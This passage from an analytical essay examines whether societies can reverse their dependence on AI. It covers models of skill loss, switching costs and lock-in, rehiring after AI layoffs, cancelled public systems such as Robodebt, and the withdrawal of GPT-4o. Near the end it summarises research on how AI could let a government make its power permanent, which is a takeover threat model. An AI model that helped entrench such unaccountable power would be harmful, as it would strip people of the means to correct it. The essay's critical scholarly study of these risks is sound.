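The first half describes learning. It happens at rate $\alpha$, only on the tasks that people still do themselves ($1-D$), and it slows as they approach mastery ($1-H$). It is also proportional to the skill they already have, plus a small amount $\varepsilon$ that stands for what schools or training could restore from nothing. The second half describes forgetting, at rate $\beta$, which grows with delegation. A further equation governs delegation itself:

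$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \gamma\,(K-H)(1-D)D + \delta D(1-D)\bar{D}$$

People delegate more when the capability of AI, $K$, exceeds their own, and more still when others around them delegate ($\bar{D}$ is the average level of delegation). The parameters $\gamma$ and $\delta$ set the strength of these two pressures. The equations form a loop in which delegation erodes skill, the loss of skill widens the gap between people and AI, and the wider gap leads to more delegation.

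Park and colleagues simulated 100 people at many levels of AI capability, $K$, where 1 means that AI matches a human expert. People's average capability stayed above 0.80 when $K$ was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at a $K$ of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90, and 0.05 at 0.95. They call the steepest point of this fall $K^*$ and put it at about 0.85, or between 0.82 and 0.92 under other assumptions. The paradox in the paper's title is that a slightly better AI can leave people much less capable. On an average of four benchmarks, they place GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 at 0.96 two years later. If the threshold is real, AI has already crossed it on these benchmarks, though they may overstate its practical ability.

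There is little evidence that the threshold, $K^*$, is real. To set the forgetting rate, Park and colleagues fitted the model to one figure from each of several studies, including the Polish and Turkish ones. A curve with one adjustable number can always pass through one point, so these fits could not have shown the model to be wrong. For the Polish study, they also treated the doctors as continuously exposed to AI, although nearly half of the examinations were done without it. In a broader test, the model fits school mathematics scores in 15 countries well, but scores have fallen for many reasons and show no sudden collapse. Park and colleagues themselves call $K^*$ a hypothesis derived from the model and say that the evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold.

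### Is the loss permanent by assumption?

Park and colleagues write that a society which delegated a skill for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover it. They say that this irreversibility emerges from the mathematics rather than being assumed. The relevant factor is $H+\varepsilon$, where $H$ is capability. If people stop using AI altogether ($D=0$), then with the paper's standard values ($\alpha = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$), capability grows about 25 times faster at $H=0.5$ than at $H=0$. If $\varepsilon$ were zero, a skill that had completely gone would never return.

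But a slow start does not last, because each bit of recovered skill speeds up the next. The time needed to climb from $H_0$ to $H_1$ without AI is:

$$t = \frac{1}{\alpha(1+\varepsilon)} \ln\frac{(H_1+\varepsilon)(1-H_0)}{(H_0+\varepsilon)(1-H_1)}$$

Going from 1% to 50% of full skill takes about 78 units of time, which matches a figure in the paper's sensitivity analysis. Elsewhere the paper gives about 2,000 units for a recovery from zero to 50%, but the formula gives 92. The larger figure seems to come from assuming that recovery continues at its slow initial rate. The units also have no fixed length, since the fitted forgetting rates are per session in one case and per week or month in others, so these results do not establish that recovery would take "centuries".

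With the standard forgetting rate of 0.03 and everything delegated, capability takes about 153 time units to fall from 99% to 1%. With AI gone, it takes about 168 to climb back. In this model, a society that stopped using AI could therefore regain a skill almost as fast as it had lost it. People stay dependent mainly because of the delegation equation, under which they keep choosing AI while it is available and better than they are, and so get no practice. This dependence is serious, but it is more a problem of will and coordination than of lost ability.

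Near-permanent loss in the strict sense results from the choice of equation. If learning did not depend on existing skill, the factor $H+\varepsilon$ would drop out and the climb from 1% to 50% would take 14 units instead of 78. Neither version obviously fits every case. Individuals can learn from scratch, and people who once knew something have usually kept part of it. Park and colleagues allow for this by setting $\varepsilon$ at 0.25 for an individual, which cuts the 78 units to 28. The proportional version suits a profession better, since the number of people it can train depends on the number who can teach. The imaginary agency with two caseworkers left also followed the proportional version, and its recovery still took only six years.

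Researchers could settle some of this by taking AI away from groups with different amounts of remaining skill and timing their recovery. Park and colleagues propose such studies. They also cite the Turkish experiment as early support for their view of recovery, but nobody retested the pupils later, so it provides no evidence either way.

### Skills that nobody missed

An optimist can reply that people have given up many skills without regret. Few adults do long division by hand, and hardly anyone wants to go back to it. Park and colleagues accept the example, but explain it mainly by how little calculators replaced, which left people plenty of other thinking to practise. They estimate, very roughly, that calculators took over 1% of people's mental tasks and that AI could take over 80%.

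They also tested the argument that people will move their effort to something else. In a version of the model with two skills, people who lost one to AI and put all the time saved into the other ended up slightly more capable overall, but they lost both skills once AI was good at both.

Scope can't be the whole explanation, though, because losing one narrow skill can be dangerous. Van de Sande and colleagues, who also mention calculators, argue that reallocating skill becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to keep the abilities they would need if the automation were missing, degraded or misleading. A calculator rarely misleads anyone, and a spare one costs very little. Someone who has forgotten long division can still tell that 30 times 40 is not 12. Software that reads scanned forms for the benefits agency is fairly similar, since a clerk can compare its output with the page. But if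 software decides whether an illness prevents someone from working, a person who could no longer make that judgement would have trouble noticing its mistakes, and the agency could not buy a substitute at short notice.

The optimist's examples are therefore good evidence that losing a skill can be harmless, but weaker evidence that people can regain a lost skill, since hardly anyone has tried to revive the use of long division.

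### Practising without AI

The obvious safeguard is to keep doing some of the work by hand. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off, and to track results with and without it separately. Park and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration already recommends that pilots fly manually more often during quiet parts of a flight.

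Simulations by Park and colleagues suggest that the amount of practice matters a good deal. With $K$ at 0.9 and no practice rule, average capability settled at 0.159, even though the simulated AI failed at random 5% of the time. When people had to do 20% of tasks without AI, it settled at 0.305, which is 92% higher. That is still less than a third of full skill, although Park and colleagues describe it as preserving the majority of human capability. Keeping more than half of full skill required doing 40% of tasks without AI.

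In the Polish study, doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, then unaided work doesn't protect a skill when people do that work less attentively. People might need a reason to concentrate when they practise, such as a score that somebody reads. They should also practise on hard cases. If a benefits agency gave its staff one claim in five to decide, but only simple ones, the work wouldn't maintain their judgement. To preserve the profession as well, the agency would have to give some of those claims to trainees and have experienced staff explain their decisions in writing.

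People may resist such rules when others are free to use AI. In *Impact of AI Tools on Learning Outcomes*, Benedek and Sziklai (2025) randomly assigned half of a class at Corvinus University of Budapest to study and sit exams without AI. They promised extra points to whichever group did worse, so that neither would suffer on average, and the university's ethics board and student council both approved the plan. Students still complained to the press and eventually to the state secretary for higher education. The researchers had to merge the groups for the final exam, and so lost the comparison they had planned.

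Tools like the Turkish tutor may be easier to accept, because learners keep the AI and still have to think. They could work for training, but an agency can only find out whether its staff could manage without AI by having them work unaided, which is slower. Park and colleagues estimate that one AI-free day a week would reduce that day's productivity by about 20%. They give no source for the figure, and the loss would be far greater where AI does a job many times faster than a person.

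## What it costs to go back

If the benefits agency can find enough teachers, it can rebuild its staff. Its managers then have to decide whether rebuilding is worth the cost, which has several parts and is easy to miscalculate.

### The parts of the cost

Money already spent should not count. If the agency paid 200 for its software three years ago, that money is gone whether or not it keeps the software, and so is the severance it paid its caseworkers. Next year's licence fee does count, because the agency can still avoid paying it.

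Switching costs are the money and effort the agency spends to move from one way of working to the other. It has to recruit and train people, convert files, perhaps end a contract early, and run both processes while the new staff learn. Individuals face switching costs too. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* gives the example of someone who wants to leave a large integrated computing platform for separate services that are cheaper and more private. That person knows the old tools well, the new ones may not work together, and colleagues would have to switch too.

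The agency also gives up whatever the AI was saving it. If AI decides claims for 60 a year and people would cost 100, going back costs 40 a year for as long as people do the work. This loss can be small, and there is none if the AI was saving nothing. In a survey by the research firm Gartner of 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, 80% reported workforce reductions, but Angelo (2026) reports in Fortune that the cuts were not associated with higher returns.

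Other people may rely on the system as well. Perhaps landlords accept the agency's instant confirmations as proof of income, and a neighbouring agency's software reads its decisions automatically. The agency's accounts don't include what these others would lose if it went back, so it may ignore their losses and go back too readily. But the accounts also leave out the harm to wrongly refused claimants, which could make the agency go back too late.

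### Harm that persists

An invented example shows how switching costs can keep a harmful system in place. Over the next five years, AI would cost the agency 60 a year and human staff 100. Rebuilding the staff, once they have gone, costs 150. Let $h$ be the yearly harm that the AI does, in the same units, and ignore the cost of setting up the AI. Before adopting it, the agency should have compared:

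$$5(60 + h) \quad \text{with} \quad 5 \times 100$$

Any harm above 40 a year would have argued against adoption. Once the staff have left, the comparison is between:

$$5(60 + h) \quad \text{and} \quad 150 + 5 \times 100$$

Now only a harm above 70 justifies going back. Harms between 40 and 70 persist, although nobody would choose them afresh.

The gap depends on how far ahead the agency looks, because it spreads the 150 over the years in which it expects to benefit. If it looks ten years ahead, the threshold for going back falls from 70 to 55. If it looks one year ahead, the threshold rises to 190, so managers who plan only as far as the next budget would tolerate much more harm before going back. A set-up cost for the AI also widens the gap, because it lowers the level of harm that would justify not adopting it. If installation costs 50, that level is just 30.

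If the price of AI instead falls from 60 to 20, the threshold for going back rises to 110, but the threshold for adopting also rises, to 80. An agency that then keeps a system doing harm of 75 isn't keeping it because of its earlier decision, since it would adopt the system today.

Economists call this kind of gap hysteresis, meaning that an effect outlasts its cause. *Hysteresis losses in economics* (2015) describes firms that pay for research, distribution and hiring to enter a new market and cannot recover that money if they leave. Leaving has its own costs, such as severance pay. A firm may therefore stay in a market it would not now enter. Richard Baldwin, Paul Krugman and Avinash Dixit developed this idea in papers published in 1989.

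Dixit's work shows that a firm that cannot foresee how conditions will change may sensibly put up with losses for a while, because things may improve and it would have to pay to return if it left. Suppose the agency's AI now does harm of 75 a year, which is above the threshold. The supplier is working on a repair, and from next year harm is equally likely to fall to 35 or rise to 115. Counting harm as a cost, going back at once costs 650 over the five years, and never going back costs 675 on average. Waiting a year, and then going back only if the repair fails, costs 600 on average. Li's argument for keeping options open before an irreversible choice can therefore support keeping the AI, because the agency could not recover the money it spent on rebuilding. But if a year's delay raised the cost of rebuilding from 150 to more than 250, the agency should go back at once.

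*Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* shows that the range in which firms do nothing tends to widen as sunk costs grow. Greater uncertainty does not always widen it. Well-entrenched firms are more likely to leave when shocks are persistent. The agency has more reason to act on a harm that looks permanent than on an equally large one that may soon pass.

### When the cost becomes prohibitive

A change is costly to reverse if someone with enough money could pay to undo it, and irreversible if no amount of money could undo it. In practice, cost can prevent a reversal long before it becomes impossible, even when the reversal is worth paying for.

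If the harm is 80 a year, keeping the AI costs 700 over five years, including the harm, and going back costs 650, so the public would gain by going back. But the agency would need 250 in the first year for rebuilding and salaries, and the finance ministry has cut its budget to the 60 that the AI costs. The benefit would go to claimants, who cannot lend the agency the money. The cost is prohibitive for the agency, though the state could pay it without much trouble.

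### Increasing returns and lock-in

So far we have considered the agency's decision on its own. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) studies what happens when each adopter makes a technology more attractive to the next. AI may work this way if suppliers learn from each customer and other companies build products that connect to it. Human casework can also become more attractive as more agencies use it, because a large profession supports colleges and experienced supervisors.

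In the model, adopters arrive one at a time and in random order. Some naturally prefer technology A and others prefer B, but all of them also value having company. Let A be AI and B be human staff, and take an agency that leans towards staff. In the notation of *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, slightly simplified, it gets $a + s\,n_A$ from AI and $b + s\,n_B$ from staff, where $b$ is greater than $a$, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers who have already chosen each, and $s$ is the value of each earlier adopter. It chooses AI anyway when:

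$$n_A - n_B > \frac{b - a}{s}$$

If $b - a$ is 10 and $s$ is 0.5, this happens once AI is more than 20 adopters ahead. From then on every newcomer picks AI, whatever its natural preference, so the lead can only grow. Arthur proved that one technology or the other eventually locks in. If the two kinds of adopter are equally common and equally attached to their favourites, each technology starts with an even chance, and the random order in which adopters arrive decides the result.

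Arthur concluded that the winner is not necessarily the better technology and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not easily dislodge it. With the same numbers as above, the subsidy needed grows with AI's lead. A government would have to pay the next staff-leaning agency more than 40 to choose staff when AI is 100 adopters ahead, and more than 90 when it is 200 ahead.

The model supports the pessimists less than it may seem to. Its adopters choose once and never reconsider, so it explains newcomers' choices better than it explains why existing users stay. Human work also had an enormous lead when AI arrived, and people adopted AI anyway, so a large enough advantage in cost or quality can overcome a lead.

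The payoff formula in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (June 2026), $P_A(n_A)/C_A + r\,n_A$, adapts Arthur's. Quality divided by effort replaces the fixed preference $a$, and $r$ plays the part of $s$. The effect of one more adopter on everyone's payoff is then:

$$\frac{dU_A}{dn_A} = \frac{1}{C_A}\frac{dP_A}{dn_A} + r$$

In Arthur's version this is $r$, so AI gets more attractive with every adopter. Here, $dP_A/dn_A$ is negative once widespread delegation lowers quality. AI still gets more attractive with each adopter as long as $r$ outweighs the loss of quality, but it gets less attractive if quality falls fast enough. The paper's text allows quality to rise at first and fall only past some threshold, although the condition printed with the formula requires it to fall throughout.

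Dividing by effort also means that a less reliable method can score higher than a more reliable one. A method that succeeds 90% of the time with 3 units of effort scores 0.3, while one that succeeds 60% of the time with 1 unit scores 0.6. That ranking may be reasonable for methods of writing first drafts, but it is a very bad way to compare methods for deciding disability claims.

The paper argues that careful users may be drawn into delegating because they fall behind the majority. It adds that this state can become unstable as undetected errors build up, and that a lasting minority who check their work may prevent it. These possibilities are theoretical and not supported by data. The formula also leaves out switching costs, which might keep users from leaving even if AI became unattractive.

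### Was a better outcome attainable?

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that people often call a market locked in when all they have shown is that past choices matter. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence by asking whether anyone knew of a better outcome and could have reached it:

- First-degree: an early choice lasts but does no harm. The agency might have picked one of two equally good suppliers and stayed with it for decades.
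- Second-degree: the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known this when making it. People regret it, and it is costly to change.
- Third-degree: a better outcome was known and attainable, either at the time or later, but people failed to obtain it.

Only third-degree path dependence involves a mistake that someone could have avoided or could still correct. Suppose that the agency's AI does harm of 55 a year, and going back would cost more than it is worth. If the agency had good reason to expect 20, its choice was unlucky, and keeping the AI is sensible. If its own trial had shown 55 before it signed the contract, signing was an avoidable error, though keeping the AI is still sensible. If the harm is 90 and the agency keeps the AI, it is making an avoidable error now.

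A pessimist who points to a lasting harm therefore has more to prove before calling it lock-in. But the options attainable today depend partly on earlier choices, which may include unwise savings. If the agency had kept its training course open, rebuilding might have cost 50 instead of 150, and a harm of 55 would then have justified going back.

Liebowitz and Margolis also doubt that third-degree cases are common, because a known improvement gives somebody a chance to profit. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter would get 10 from technology A and only 4 from technology B, although B would be better if many people used it. Arthur expected A to win. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that B's owner could subsidise early users and recover the money from later ones. They calculate that with 100 expected adopters, B's owner could profitably spend up to 2,090 on subsidies, compared with 1,450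 for A's owner. They also dispute the popular claim that VHS video recorders beat a superior rival, Betamax. Betamax had the US market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS overtook it within months. They attribute this to VHS's longer recording time.

This reply works less well for a return from AI to people. AI suppliers own their products and can offer discounts to win early customers. Nobody owns human casework, so nobody could collect all the gains from bringing it back, though a staffing agency, a union or a government might pay for part of the return.

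### Cutting training before the AI arrives

AI adoption can become harder to reverse even before it happens, because of what Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". When firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to invest in learning it, and they put their money into AI instead. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more necessary, which seems to confirm the original expectation.

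Cutting training can be sensible for each employer. Suppose that training a caseworker costs 30 and brings the agency 10 a year afterwards, so it pays off after three years. If managers expect the software to take over in two, they will cancel the course. If the software then arrives five years late, the agency will be short of caseworkers in the meantime and more willing to accept whatever the supplier offers. If rebuilding the staff by then costs 250 instead of 150, only a harm above 90 a year will justify going back.

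There is little evidence that this is happening. In January 2026, someone at a very small US education and training business told S&P Global researchers that many companies were using AI where they would once have recruited a young person, and predicted a loss of skills within a few years. This is one person's impression, and S&P Global also warns that recent staff cuts cannot be due to AI alone.

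Some employers are trying to avoid this danger. IBM's AI assistant for human resources handles 94% of routine queries, but the company plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles*. IBM's head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said that without such hiring there would be "no pipeline" in three to five years.

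### Companies that went back

Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs in July 2025, after introducing an AI voice bot that it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union said calls were rising and staff were working overtime. On 21 August the bank reversed the cuts and admitted that the jobs had not been redundant, IBTimes UK reports. The bank reversed the cuts so soon that it probably had little to rebuild.

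Klarna, a Swedish payments company, went further before it reversed course. Its workforce fell from 5,500 to 3,400, and it said publicly that AI could do every job people do. Customers became less satisfied, and by mid-2025 its chief executive had begun to rehire. This account comes from Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026), which does not say how many people returned. Ford's case was more a correction than a reversal, because it continued to use AI. Over three years it hired, promoted or rehired 350 veteran engineers to mentor younger staff and fix quality problems that automated systems had missed.

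Several surveys suggest that such cases are common, but most come from companies that sell related services or software. Careerminds sells workforce-planning software and help for laid-off workers. Orgvue's *New research exposes the complexity of deploying AI systems in the workforce* (2026) also promotes planning software. Robert Half, which reports that three in ten employers cut positions after introducing AI, is a staffing agency that earns money when firms hire. SHL, whose survey appears in People Matters' *Nearly 1 in 5 workers laid off due to AI are asked*, sells tools for assessing and recruiting staff.

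| Publisher | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Orgvue | 300 US human resources managers, September 2025 | 32% of organisations that cut jobs to save money through AI had to rehire |
| Careerminds | 600 human resources professionals who had made layoffs in the past year, February 2026 | 35.6% rehired for more than half of the roles they cut, and another 32.7% for a quarter to a half |
| Robert Half, in IBTimes UK | Nearly 2,000 US hiring managers | Nearly a third of those who cut a job because of AI later rehired for the same or similar work |
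| SHL, in People Matters | Over 1,000 workers in each of the US and UK, June and July 2026 | Nearly one in five in the US said they lost a job to AI and their employer then asked them back |

SHL's figure is hard to believe. It would mean that about a fifth of the US workers surveyed had been laid off because of AI and then invited back. The headline of Hong's *‘AI rebounding’* (2026), in Fortune, changes this to a fifth of the workers whom AI had replaced, a far smaller group. In early 2026, Gallup asked people who were out of work after a layoff for the main reason, and only 1% named AI or automation. Gallup's question excluded anyone already back at work, and some workers may not know why they lost their jobs, but that hardly explains so large a difference.

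Another Orgvue finding became stronger as it was repeated. HRreview's *AI regret* reports that in Orgvue's 2025 survey of 1,000 business leaders, 39% had made redundancies after introducing AI, and 55% of those acknowledged mistakes in their redundancy choices. IBTimes UK reports that the 39% had made people redundant specifically because of AI, and that the 55% admitted the decision itself was a mistake. HRreview's wording could include leaders who regretted which jobs they cut but were still glad to have made cuts.

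Employment records suggest that rehiring is more modest. Jacobs's *New data shows companies are rehiring former employees as AI falls short* reports that the analytics company Visier examined data on 2.4 million workers at 142 companies and found that about 5.3% of laid-off employees later returned to the same employer. The rate had been steady for years and had only recently begun to rise. This is consistent with the surveys of firms, since an employer can bring back a job and hire someone new for it. But the rate covers layoffs of every kind, and its steadiness suggests that some rehiring is routine. HRD's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* reports research in which 38% of employers that reversed AI-related cuts said that AI had needed more oversight than expected, and the same share said that demand had grown.

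In Careerminds' survey, rehiring cost more than the layoffs had saved at 30.9% of organisations, cancelled out the savings at 42.4%, and cost less than the savings at the other 26.7%. The report's heading gives the share whose cuts "cost more than they saved" as 75%, but that includes the firms that broke even. Former staff may also want more money to return. Only 6.6% of the US workers in SHL's survey would refuse outright to go back, but nearly half would want a significant pay rise. If the benefits agency had to pay its returning caseworkers 110 a year instead of 100, its threshold for going back would rise from 70 to 80.

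### Early reversals and later ones

These cases show that some firms do go back after replacing people with AI. They are weaker evidence about going back after ten years, partly because of how researchers found them. Careerminds reports that only 2.1% of companies waited more than a year to rehire, but it surveyed people who had made layoffs in the previous twelve months, so it could hardly have found many slow reversals.

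Early reversals are also cheaper. If the agency changes its mind after six months, most of its old staff are still looking for work, so rebuilding costs 20, and the AI is so unreliable that checking its work brings its cost to 95 a year. Over a five-year horizon, any harm above 9 a year justifies going back. Years later, rebuilding might cost 300 and the AI only 20 a year, which would raise the threshold to 140 a year. The same managers, with the same concern for claimants, could reverse promptly in the first case and never in the second.

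Most of the firms that rehired seem to have done so because the AI disappointed them or because they needed more staff. Kulveit and colleagues worry about AI that does its job well while people who no longer have influence bear the loss. An employer would have no financial reason to reverse that. A union did press Commonwealth Bank to reconsider, but the union argued that the bank still needed the workers.

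Gartner forecasts that by 2027 half of the companies that blamed job cuts on AI will rehire people for similar work, often under new titles. This would mostly reverse cuts made a few years earlier, but it could make later reversals cheaper if companies learn from it to keep training people. Nearly a third of respondents to a Careerminds survey said their AI layoffs had affected entry-level jobs most. A company that brings back only experienced staff meets its immediate need but will have few people to promote when those employees retire.

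## Whether a reversal can win political support

The firms that rehired staff needed little more than their managers' agreement. The benefits agency would need a minister to defend the reversal, the finance ministry to pay for it and perhaps a new law. Several groups would also have reasons to resist. The supplier would want to keep its contract, the finance ministry would already have spent the savings elsewhere, and claimants with simple cases would be getting their money in minutes instead of weeks.

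The people whom the system harms are harder to organise. If the agency's costs are in millions of pounds, and the harm of 80 a year falls on 20,000 people, each loses £4,000 a year. Together they would gain a lot by ending the system, but one who spent £5,000 on a successful campaign would spend more than they saved that year, and would do better to let somebody else pay. Some may not know that their refusal was wrong. The supplier, with a contract worth up to £60 million a year, can easily justify paying a lobbyist.

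### Why early choices last in politics

The longer a policy lasts, the more people arrange their affairs around it. Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) applies increasing returns, familiar from Arthur's model, to politics. He illustrates the idea with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. Adding one black ball at the start raises the chance of drawing black from 50% to 67%. Once the urn holds 50 balls of each colour, adding one raises it only to 50.5%. A campaign against an AI system may likewise achieve more in the system's first year of use than in its tenth.

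Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to path dependence. People join a cause when they expect others to join, so a group that has already organised has an advantage. Laws bind those who dislike them, and whoever holds power can rewrite the rules to keep it. It is also hard to tell which policy caused which result, so mistaken beliefs can survive for years.

Liebowitz and Margolis argued that markets have some protection against bad early choices, because someone can profit from a known improvement. Pierson replies that this protection is much weaker in politics. No rival agency can open and win over the claimants. Politicians also tend to look only as far as the next election, while the cost of switching comes early and the benefit late. With harm of 80 a year, going back saves the public 50 over five years. Over two years, however, going back costs 350 and keeping the AI costs 280,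 even if the minister counts all the harm to claimants. A minister facing an election in two years therefore has a reason to leave the problem to a successor.

Politicians may also deliberately make their policies hard to repeal, because they expect their opponents to win office one day. A long contract with a supplier can have this effect whether or not anyone intends it.

### Turning profit into influence

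Pierson explains why existing policies last, and the feedback between money and politics that Kulveit and colleagues describe could make those policies even harder to change. They cite as a precedent the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing both state policy and public attitudes. In their view, the connections between the economy, the state and culture do not inherently favour human interests. The connections that let a government restrain a company also let the company use its money to limit what the government does.

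Some remedies could weaken the public's position further. If AI took most jobs and the government taxed AI profits to pay everyone an income, people would be better off than with no income, but they would depend on the state for money while it no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people who have lost economic power would have to rely entirely on political power. They also expect direct limits on AI to work mostly as stopgaps, because the more profit a limit prevents, the more firms gain by evading it.

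This account of how political support for reversal could shrink is plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues do not measure how much influence AI profits buy. They propose tracking the use of AI in lobbying, which would give some early evidence.

### Systems that governments cancelled

Governments have often given up automated systems. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 systems that public bodies had cancelled, paused or banned, with 33 in North America, 21 in Europe (ten of them in the United Kingdom) and seven in Australia and New Zealand. The cases date from 2020 or earlier, so nearly all the systems were simpler than today's AI.

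Only 31 of the 61 cases involved systems that had gone into full use. Another 18 were bans or moratoriums that mostly came before any known use, nine were systems that ended after a trial, and three never got past planning. The most common reason, in 31 cases, was that officials doubted whether the system worked. Civil society groups had criticised or protested against 26, journalists had published critical investigations of 24, and legal action contributed to 19. Many cases had several causes. Of the 31 systems in full use, 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge, so officials often needed prompting to end a system.

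Redden and colleagues studied 12 cases closely. These five show how the triggers and the time taken varied:

| System | Dates | What helped to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan: detecting fraud in unemployment claims | 2013–2015 | Pressure from the federal government and a federal lawsuit |
| Illinois: predicting harm to children | 2015–2017 | Errors and alarming language, according to a news report |
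| Baden-Württemberg, Germany: predicting crime | 2015–2019 | An independent review of the trial |
| Netherlands: scoring people for the risk of welfare fraud | 2014–2020 | A ruling that the system violated human rights |
| Los Angeles: predicting crime with PredPol | 2009–2020 | A community campaign and a critical report by the police inspector general |

Michigan's reversal was the most complete. Staff took over fraud assessments again, and in 2017 the state passed a law requiring them to do them manually. Indiana had a harder time leaving a system that wrongly denied thousands of people food stamps, medical cover and other benefits. Its supplier expected it to honour the contract, and the two fought a long and expensive court case.

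These cases show that reversal can win support, but not how often it does. Redden and colleagues looked only for cancelled systems, and most governments kept no register of the systems they used, so nobody could calculate what share of all systems the 61 cancelled ones represented. Like the cases of companies that rehired workers, these are also weak evidence about AI that works well. The Dutch ruling is a partial exception because the court objected to the system on human rights grounds, not simply for its mistakes.

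### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme took longer to stop than its faults seemed to warrant. To find people who had been overpaid benefits, it averaged their yearly income across the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first six months, then lost the job and claimed benefits. Averaging would assign A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 with no earnings, and the government would demand money back. The calculation needed no AI, but the scheme automated it on a huge scale and left people to prove they did not owe the debt.

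In November 2014 the Department of Social Services received advice that averaging did not comply with the law, according to the legal magazine LSJ. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later found no evidence that this advice reached the separate department developing the scheme. Its report dates the start of the pilot to April 2015. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's banking regulator. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says the scheme continued even though tribunals rejected averaging in many individual cases and several oversight bodies held inquiries.

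The decisive pressure came from the courts. In 2019 a university student challenged the scheme in the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid. In Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government that later came to power said that the scheme ended only in 2020, after the court had ruled against the previous government. But on the royal commission's dates, the government stopped raising debts solely by averaging in November 2019, days before the ruling, which suggests that the prospect of losing in court was enough. It stopped five years after the legal advice and nearly three years after public criticism became heavy.

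The Australian government agreed in November 2020 to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation's *Timeline of the Robodebt scandal*. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government had taken the money from 381,000 people. The repayments came too late for some families, and mothers told the royal commission about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

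Robodebt was also a financial failure. It was part of a package meant to save A$1.5 billion over five years, but it cost government agencies A$971 million even before the settlement, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. Australia did stop the scheme and return the money it had collected. But if a government can defend an unlawful and wasteful system for this long, it may spend much longer defending one that is lawful and saves money.

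### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Resistance can also come from people who like a system. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from the models users could choose in ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a companion. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite new protests, after reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

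The episode shows that a small, strongly attached group can delay a withdrawal even when the company needs nobody's permission. The delay can be short, though, as OpenAI went ahead after six months. Although 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could still be several hundred thousand people, they had little power once everyone else had moved on.

Like the rollback in April 2025, it is weak evidence about reversal, because people kept using AI throughout. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to please its subscribers and to stop running an old model. A minister who ended automated benefit decisions would face a larger group, and one that could vote, because everyone with a simple claim would have to wait longer.

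### Could the chance to reverse close for good?

A government that ran its administration and army on AI might not have to take notice of judges, voters, journalists or customers, as those in charge have had to so far. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines whether such a government could make its rule permanent. It comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper uses "AGI" to mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any person.

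Finnveden and colleagues begin with why governments have fallen in the past. Foreign armies invaded, leaders died, new technologies changed people's values, or supporters rebelled. A coup often needs soldiers to join it or stand aside, but AI systems designed to serve the government would do neither. AI also doesn't age, which would remove the problem of succession, although one analysis they mention found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. A government that dominated the world would have no foreign army to fear.

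Such an institution could store its goals in an AI system, keep copies in many places, and correct errors by comparing them. When a new question arose, it could ask a fresh copy of the original system. Finnveden and colleagues think the institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. They say this would be feasible but don't claim that it is likely. They add that some stability might be good, for instance if it protected people's right to change things by voting.

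The philosopher William MacAskill goes further in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) and argues that events within our lifetimes are reasonably likely to have effects that last as long as civilisation. In one example, a dominant power writes a constitution and builds an AGI whose goal is to enforce it. Its leaders could start before they had all the technology they needed. They might secure their power for ten years, use that time to secure it for another 20, and then for another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

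Whether this works depends on how the risk of losing power changes over time. Suppose, with invented figures, that the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in each period. If every period lasts ten years, they have about a 35% chance of keeping power for a century. If each period is twice as long as the last and the risk per period stays at 10%, they have the same 35% chance of keeping power for more than 10,000 years. If the risk also halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power. The argument therefore holds only if the leaders get better at keeping power faster than new threats appear. MacAskill gives reasons to expect this, such as better forecasting and surveillance, but there is no historical example of it.

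MacAskill assumes that AGI is reasonably likely to arrive in our lifetimes and to cause an explosion of new technology. People who expect AI to spread slowly may reject that assumption, and with it his claim that permanent effects are likely soon. Their objection would not apply to Finnveden and colleagues, who ask what becomes possible once AGI exists, however long it takes to arrive.

### The "reversibility threshold"

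Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes a way for the chance to close without a dictator. Visible crises take money and staff away from long-term planning. Officials come to see human deliberation as slow and hand more decisions to AI, and they gradually lose the ability to challenge its recommendations. The "reversibility threshold" is the point beyond which normal institutional processes can no longer restore that ability. Slightly simplified, the model is:

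$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1 - \delta D_t - \alpha u_t)$$

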